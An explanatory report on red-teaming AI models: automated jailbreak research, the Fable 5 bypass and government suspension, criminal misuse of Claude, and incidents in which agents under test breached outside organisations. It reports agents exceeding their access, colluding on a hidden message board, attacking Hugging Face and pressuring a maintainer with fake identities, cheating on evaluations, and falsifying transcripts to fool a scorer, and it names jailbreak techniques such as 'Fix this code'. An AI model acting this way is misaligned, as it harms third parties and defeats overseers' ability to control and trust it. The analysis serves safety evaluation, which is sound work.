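The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* used an existing language model to suggest attacks. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model specifically to attack two larger ones whose weights are public, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They started the attacker on versions of the target that refuse less often and moved it to harder versions as it improved.

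The researchers trained a separate attacker for each harmful request. They chose requests that an attacker without this training had tried thousands of times with no success, and counted an answer as harmful only if it met every item on a strict list. Against gpt-oss-120b, the trained attackers' average success rate on a single try was between 26% and 61%, depending on the request. Against Gemma, it ranged from under 1% to 50%.

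By the rule of three, 3,000 failures in a row would put an attacker's success rate below 0.1%. Burzyński and colleagues show that a differently trained attacker can do hundreds of times better than that against the same target, getting the same request answered more than half the time. A developer that made thousands of attempts with the untrained attacker would have seen them all fail, which would have looked like strong evidence that the target would not answer the request.

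Two rival training methods did badly in the same tests, which covered 12 combinations of request and target. Training directly on the final target made no progress in 11 of them, and an established method called the propensity bound scored at or near zero in 11 as well. The propensity bound failed partly because the attacking model often kept refusing to take part in red-teaming, a failure that looks much like a strong defence in a table of results.

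The ranking changed when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 new ones. The propensity bound did best, with success rates of 60% on Gemma and 63% on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 44% and 54% for the new method. So a developer can't choose the best automated attacker once and rely on it for everything. It would be safer to run several and count a request as resistant only if all of them fail.

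This method requires the target's weights because the researchers have to alter the target to make the practice versions. The developer's red team therefore has an advantage if the model is closed, but any attacker with enough computing power has the same advantage if the weights are open.

OpenAI has trained an automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, and says its earlier models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections. It used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. This is probably a good way to make the model safer, but it makes GPT-Red less useful for testing the result. If GPT-Red now fails against GPT-5.6, the model may resist prompt injection in general, or only the kinds GPT-Red tends to produce. Nasr and colleagues warned that developers shouldn't treat automated attacks as the target a defence has to beat. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers too, and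 they can better tell which explanation is right.

### Agents that do the research

A newer approach is to have AI agents do the work of a security researcher. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose an explanation of why a target might fail and write down what evidence would refute it before designing an attack to test it. The system keeps explanations that repeated tests confirm. The targets were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models.

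Mao and colleagues collected 117 such explanations and sorted them into eight families. They then tested the explanations on new cases, with only one attack attempt per case. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods.

The new system's lead over other methods may be smaller than it looks. Its research agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the five other methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to look for attacks, so some of the improvement could come from using stronger models. Replaying the attacks that the test sets' makers had published succeeded about 37% of the time, averaged in the same way, which was better than any of those five methods. On one of the three test sets, it slightly beat the new system. A developer that replaced a library of known attacks with an automated attacker could easily end up with a weaker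 red team.

In one experiment, they removed the component that periodically reviews the explanations for gaps and false successes. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but on new cases it fell by 17.8 percentage points. An automated red team's success rate during its search is therefore a poor measure of how well its findings apply to new cases, which are mostly what users will supply.

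Explanations are also easier to act on than a list of successful prompts. When Mao and colleagues fixed the conditions that their explanations identified, the attack success rate on one test set fell by 41 percentage points, about 14 more than with the best general-purpose defence. An explanation of why an attack works can also suggest other attacks, which partly addresses a weakness of the earlier search program. It isn't clear how far the agents went beyond ideas that people had already published.

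### Whether testers fall behind as models improve

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 so far doesn't fit very well with the idea that jailbreaking depends mainly on outwitting the target. If jailbreaking did depend on that, people would gradually lose the ability to do it as models became more capable than humans. Developers would see more null results, and those results would become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

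GPT-5.6 Sol is a much better hacker than GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Despite this large gain in ability, the UK AI Security Institute's testers still broke Sol's safeguards, often within hours. They had broken GPT-5.5's in six hours. These times aren't precise enough to show a trend, and the testers may have had better access or tools the second time.

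Part of the explanation may be that attackers also face safeguards outside the main model. OpenAI's include fast classifiers and a separate monitoring model, which don't automatically become more capable when the main model does. An attacker who can fool the monitor may find a more capable main model more useful rather than harder to break.

A model's resistance depends on how its developer trained it as well as on how capable it is. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the same search program, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, always succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. The attacker that Burzyński and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters and could break a target with about 120 billion. Size is a crude measure of capability, since a newer small model can match an older large one, but practice against a particular target seems to make up for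 a considerable lack of general ability.

Testers could still fall behind later. The small attacker succeeded against open-weight models that lacked the layers of monitoring protecting GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute's testers had an inside view that a developer could withdraw. People who search without AI systems will probably find it harder to keep up than people who use them, as several of OpenAI's outside testers already do. For teams that do, the gap between the model being tested and the best AI system they can use matters more than the gap between the model and the testers themselves.

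## What outsiders and real misusers found after release

Once a model is public, any user can look for ways around its safeguards, and what users find is a check on the red team's result. The most public check of this kind was on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak, but three days after launch the US government restricted the model because outsiders had got past some of its safeguards.

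### Testing before the launch

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the version with fewer safeguards, available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

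In its system card, Anthropic said Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A complete bypass of the classifiers would therefore give an attacker the whole difference in capability between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. They spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports 1,000 hours of testing. If 10,000 members of the public had each spent an hour trying to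 break the model in its first three days, they would have matched those 1,000 hours by the time the government stepped in, even if they were only a tenth as productive as the testers.

The null result was also limited to universal jailbreaks. CNAS, a US think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Fable 5's system card reports a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Presumably it didn't work on enough kinds of request to count as universal. Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

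### The bypass and the export-control order

*Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, June 12, 2026) reported that a researcher had got past Fable 5's filters within 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both accounts could be true, since overcoming a model's refusals is easier than getting past a separate classifier that blocks the most dangerous subjects.

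A report by researchers at Amazon had much bigger consequences. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes. According to Anthropic, the model also produced code in one case showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the technique as a simple one in which the prompt was "Fix this code".

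On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

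The government explained little in public. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. CyberScoop reported that the reasoning was that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. S&P Global reported that Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, declined at a later House hearing to confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report about Amazon's chief executive.

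A letter to the Commerce Secretary from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the action raised important questions for the wider US AI industry. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that such restrictions might sometimes be justified but needed a transparent, risk-based process. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

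The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Users had already found the original version too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

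### Whether the testers missed anything important

The episode looks bad to critics of the testing because, after professionals had worked for thousands of hours, outsiders needed only days to find a route that was still open, and that route was an ordinary request. Anthropic didn't say in either of its statements whether its testers had tried the same thing. Either they missed something very simple, or they tried it and Anthropic considered the result harmless enough to leave alone, a judgment the government disagreed with.

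Anthropic argues that the bypass was narrow and reached nothing dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin (unlike the margin in Clymer and colleagues' safety cases, which is about what the model can do). Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers can get answers to some of these requests, but still can't get the most harmful help. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

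Anthropic also gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Moussouris agreed that the bypass was minor. She argued that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak "minor" at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the details. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other experts' support is weaker evidence about the bypass itself than their numbers suggest.

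The demonstration exploit is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, including fixing simple or known vulnerabilities, and high-risk uses that they should block, including developing exploits. The exploit in Amazon's report may have been trivial, but it belonged to a category that the safeguards should have stopped.

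Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to reveal what else the same request might get out of a much stronger model. A more informative test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 fixed those on request, the bypass would be serious. If its classifiers intervened, Anthropic's reading would be right. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used only the vulnerabilities in the report.

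The government reasonably treated Amazon's researchers as stand-ins for an adversary, since a foreign intelligence service could very likely find anything the researchers found in three days. But this shows only that adversaries could get the same answers, which they could also have got from GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak.

The most relevant independent judgement comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement would be more convincing if CAISI had published the tests itself.

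Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was too pessimistic about the fix, but the extra false alarms suggest she was right that it would make the model worse for defenders. In another article, she complained that over-sensitive safeguards hold defenders back while the bugs remain. Even with the 99% figure, an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, in which case repeated attempts wouldn't gain much.

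According to Anthropic, nothing as serious as a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had been found by the end of June, and FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in its summer tests produced no universal jailbreak. Both results apply to the safeguards in place at the time. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests. But Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology blocked, so attackers now have many more permitted requests in which to hide a harmful one. FAR.AI's earlier biology result is therefore weaker evidence about the new version.

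### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way of measuring how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level help with severe consequences.
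- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets full marks.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance when a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

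The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability from 2021. If no other tool could find it that December, a jailbreak that let a model do so would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

Others have proposed similar criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of a scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is inviting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Before either scale came out, CNAS recommended four criteria for the government to use.

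| What it measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it covers | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate criterion |
| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
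| Whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Depth |

Under Anthropic's draft scale, Amazon's bypass would score high for discoverability, since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. The bypass would still be at level 0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a large capability gain but would score lower for discoverability, because the testers had inside information.

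### Why only severe findings should count

It makes sense to judge a red team's competitiveness on severe findings, because a safety case makes its assumption about strategies that lead to unacceptable outcomes. If any bypass counted, every red team would fail, since every leading model has narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic made a similar point about the order, saying that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Counting every bypass also wouldn't distinguish a good team from a bad one. Suppose outsiders find 30 new jailbreaks in one model, all at level 0 or 1, and two in another, both at level 4. The second model's team missed far fewer jailbreaks, but both of the ones it missed could lead to serious harm.

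This rule gives a lot of power to whoever assigns the levels. A developer that rates its own model could classify an embarrassing discovery as minor, so it would be better to set the criteria before release and let someone else apply them. The rater should also try the technique on harder tasks than the person who reported it did, because a cautious researcher may demonstrate a dangerous jailbreak on a harmless example. Minor findings should still be recorded, since several might work together. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level in that case.

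The moving baseline also causes a problem when one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Everyone can then get whatever help that model gives, so jailbreaks that unlock the same help in other models no longer count as adding capability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, in FAR.AI's tests, an attacker could expect to find a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $24. Other developers could reasonably argue that the help Grok 4.5 gives at that price is already available. Jailbreaks of their models would then score lower even though attackers as a whole had become more dangerous. A low level therefore shows that a jailbreak adds little to the existing danger, which may itself be high.

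### Reports of real misuse

Most people who have reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were researchers trying to demonstrate something. Far less is known about people who intended to use the output. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop exploits, but gives no details.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies around the world, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, which reprints a *New York Times* article. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring activity on its systems. Claude's own safeguards had not stopped the hackers from using it.

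The state-backed hackers known as GTG-1002 chose to use a commercial AI model even though its developer could watch them. This is evidence against assuming that state hackers don't need a chatbot's help. The group may have valued speed or scale more than expertise, although a weapons programme might judge the risk of exposure differently.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a lone criminal with very modest resources who uses the name Trim. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six ways around the safeguards of Claude Opus models. By June 21, Trim was advertising a product, built on those bypasses, that combined Claude Opus 4.8 with another AI model and 14 ordinary scanning tools to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim claimed to have built it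 using access to Claude bought from a reseller for $4.

The advertisement may be exaggerated. No independent test supports Trim's claim that one bypass worked 90% of the time, though another forum user confirmed the methods. If the product works at all, some of the bypasses still worked almost 12 weeks after Trim published them, far longer than the month the 2025 safety case allows for a response. A developer that saw the tutorial on the day it appeared would have had time to act, but it would have had to be watching that forum and to consider the bypasses serious enough.

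Trim's product also used a leaked copy of the instructions that Anthropic gives Fable 5, but it ran on Opus 4.8. Trim may have been unable to get past Fable 5's stronger safeguards, or may not have needed to try. For requests that Claude still refused, the tutorial recommended switching to other companies' models.

### Whether misusers rely on known techniques

The little evidence available suggests that misusers mostly rely on techniques that red teams know or could easily learn. At least one of Trim's methods involved posing as someone doing legitimate security work. At about the same time, LayerX, a security company, found that Claude would attack a network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Spokesman-Review. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks with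 Claude. A better red team wouldn't help in a case like this, because the developer already knows about the weakness and has to decide what to give up to remove it.

Many other techniques are public. CNAS cites "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that people could add to almost any request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some components of its successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 getting harmful responses from six models. Most misusers have little reason to invent their own methods when existing ones are this cheap.

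Misusers can also avoid strong safeguards by choosing another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with little effort. A lack of new attacks against the best-protected models therefore doesn't show that attackers couldn't devise any, because they may have had easier options. If the best-protected models become much more useful than the alternatives, more people will have a reason to attack them, and past misuse will be a poor guide to how hard they will try.

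The record is also biased, because it contains only misuse that somebody detected and chose to report. Most of it comes from the companies whose models were misused, which have reasons to publicise their vigilance and to keep quiet about their failures. A company is probably better at spotting familiar techniques than new ones. Suppose 100 misusers rely on known techniques and 20 on new ones, and monitoring catches half of the first group but only 5% of the second. The company will detect 50 people from the first group and one from the second, so new techniques will make up 2% of the cases it can report, although 17% of the misusers used them.

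Monitoring also has practical limits, because companies have to follow an enormous amount of activity and are wary of banning legitimate customers. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and said that this policy had significant drawbacks. Developers have no such record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

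Security companies that watch criminal forums can miss a different group, the people who don't advertise. They found Trim because Trim was looking for customers. People who discover a jailbreak sometimes keep it to themselves so that developers won't block it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to advertise. Anthropic's August post cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. If one of those states had a jailbreak for a leading model, it would have strong reason to use it sparingly and tell nobody.

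Better reporting could remove some of this bias. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect reports from everyone, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. That would quickly show whether a bypass like Amazon's gave attackers anything new. It would also give the public a record that doesn't depend on each company's account of its own model, though the record would still miss jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

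## When the AI system itself is the adversary

Subclaim 5 of the 2024 safety-case paper requires the red team to be competitive with the AI system as well as with its users. A developer can hire people who are as good at finding jailbreaks as most human attackers, but it can't hire anyone who closely resembles the system it is about to release. When the system is the adversary, it comes up with a harmful strategy without a user asking for one, perhaps because the strategy would help it finish a task or because it has aims that its developer didn't intend.

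Unlike novices, criminals and state services, an AI adversary may have more information than any one tester about the software around it, work much faster, and run in thousands of copies that share what they find. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. But it has only the access and computing power that the developer gives it or that it takes, and the developer can usually read what it writes and switch it off.

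### Comparing how well people and systems plan

Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer could evaluate how well the system plans, because a system that plans poorly is unlikely to devise a strategy the red team hasn't considered. They think a developer might be able to justify the competitiveness claim for moderately capable systems. The red team also keeps many of the advantages it has over human attackers. For example, it can retry a failed attack, while a deployed system might get only one attempt before someone notices.

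They are more doubtful about systems that collectively produce work people can't reliably check, such as thousands of pages of specialised research a day. Such systems might also plan to evade their restrictions in ways no tester would think of. Researchers who design protocols for restricting untrusted AI also doubt that human testers can stand in for far more capable systems.

Even if testers plan better than the AI system on average, the system may still find a plan they miss. Suppose the testers solve 80% of a set of planning problems and the system solves 50%. If their successes are independent, the system will solve half of the problems the testers fail, or 10% of the whole set. If the system fails every problem the testers fail, that figure is zero. A developer therefore needs to know which problems each side solved as well as the two averages.

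### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

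The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

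Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could trick it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, after investigating an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems.

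Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs of trouble. Agents in training began leaving messages for each other in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to communicate and reached the internet again.

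By early July, people at OpenAI had already seen agents do much of what they would later do in the attack. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know how significant the message board was. A better red team might not have helped much if its findings had gone to the same people and received the same response. The scale of the attack may have been harder to foresee. One of the outside investigators called it a surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and such investigators presumably expect worse behaviour than most people do.

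### Breaches at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and had assumed that they couldn't reach the internet. According to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, had left the internet connection open.

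Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, according to its post, as quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. The earliest incident was in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

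The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

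Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would go out of bounds again, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, but its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

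Misconfigured instructions made some runs look impossible to solve by legitimate means, which probably encouraged the agents to try other means. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went outside the intended scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### Cheating in ordinary tests

Agents also break the rules in much less dramatic ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. In its cyber evaluations, AISI assumes that a model that finds the hidden answer has shown the skill the task was meant to measure. But every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety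 institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

An automated monitor detected these attempts, and AISI treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. AISI also checks transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, which suggests that training strongly affects cheating. In the United States, CAISI has also found cheating and has built a tool to search its old transcripts for more.

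A set-up mistake made one AISI test impossible, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked if the infrastructure had been less secure.

### What the testers failed to foresee

None of these incidents clearly involved a strategy that people couldn't have thought of. Sharing notes, inventing identities and looking for the answers are familiar human tactics, and a competent red team could have listed them all in advance. In Anthropic's case, the models didn't have to break out, because someone had left the connection open by mistake. The incidents are weak evidence for the fear that systems will produce superhuman plans, although such plans might also be harder to detect.

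They are much better evidence that evaluators underestimated how far agents would go to complete an ordinary task. AISI says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what it saw. A red team that looks only for ways a system could pursue a grand hostile aim might not consider that it could attack an outside company for the sake of a test score.

Most of the people whose assumptions failed were running capability tests, so the incidents don't directly measure how good any red team was. But the same organisations use capability tests to judge what their models can do and which safeguards those models need. A developer that misjudges how an agent will behave in a test may also misjudge what belongs on the red team's list.

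### Whether a system can spend enough computation on planning

Clymer and colleagues offer a counterpoint to their doubts about very capable systems. A system can't spend all its computing resources on planning how to evade its restrictions, so it might do superhuman work and still be unable to plan enough to beat a red team that works on nothing else. They say it is unclear how far this argument extends.

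A model with many copies running at once can spend far more time planning an evasion than a red team can spend looking for one. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 copies around the clock, and 1% of their time goes into planning an evasion. That is 24,000 hours of planning a day. Twenty testers who each work eight hours put in 160 hours a day, so to match the model, each tester would have to accomplish as much in an hour as the model does in 150.

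OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 6% and the 700 attackers 3.5%. The attackers could use the computing power OpenAI had given them for their test tasks to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one production worker to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. If all 700 had worked throughout, that would be about 9,000 agent-hours, more than twice the 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's public demonstration. The true figure must be lower, because agents joined and left at different times. An hour of an agent's work also isn't necessarily equivalent to an hour of a person's.

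METR judged that collaboration also let the agents reach some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. A developer that tests the planning ability of a single copy could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to a thousand copies working together.

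Clymer and colleagues had thought it intuitively unlikely that a small organisation of AI systems checking each other would suddenly misbehave together unless they were all secretly willing to. In July, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. Nobody had assigned those agents to check each other, so this isn't a direct counterexample, but their written reasoning showed little sign of a long-hidden plan. METR attributes their decision to a belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful, and to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings.

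An AI system can also learn strategies during training that it later uses in an attack. OpenAI found that agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, which had reinforced the behavior. The model that drove the attack therefore didn't have to come up with the idea in July. Limiting the computing power a system uses after release wouldn't remove strategies it has already learned.

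A developer could probably keep the amount of hostile planning low by limiting each run, preventing runs from sharing work, and checking what they spend their time on. Most of the agents never joined the message board, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join, so smaller budgets might have kept the group smaller. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply after many of the runs ended early on July 12. But a developer would have to show that it takes all three measures. OpenAI had transcripts of what its agents were doing and still took a week to connect them to the attack.

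### When the system recognises a test

If a system recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in normal use. Suppose a red team has a 90% chance of finding a dangerous behaviour in a system that acts normally, but there is a 50% chance that the system recognises the exercise as a test and behaves well throughout. The team's chance of finding the behaviour is then 45%. If the developer starts from even odds that the behaviour exists and the team finds nothing, the chance that it exists is still 35%, rather than the 9% it would be if the system were certain to act normally.

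Agents that recognise a test don't always behave better. The July agents knew they were taking part in a benchmark and reasoned at length about how it would score them. METR found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of the agents it studied, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers.

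These percentages are the share of agents that tried to interfere with a test they already knew about. They don't measure the chance that a system will notice a well-disguised test, which a developer would need for the calculation above. That chance is hard to establish even after an incident. AISI says it can't yet be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far has given mixed results.

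A system can also mistake the real world for a test. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that three Anthropic models, whose instructions described a simulation, treated the real systems they found as part of it. Once there was evidence that the targets were real, the three models behaved differently. A developer therefore can't assume that a result about awareness in one of its models applies to the next.

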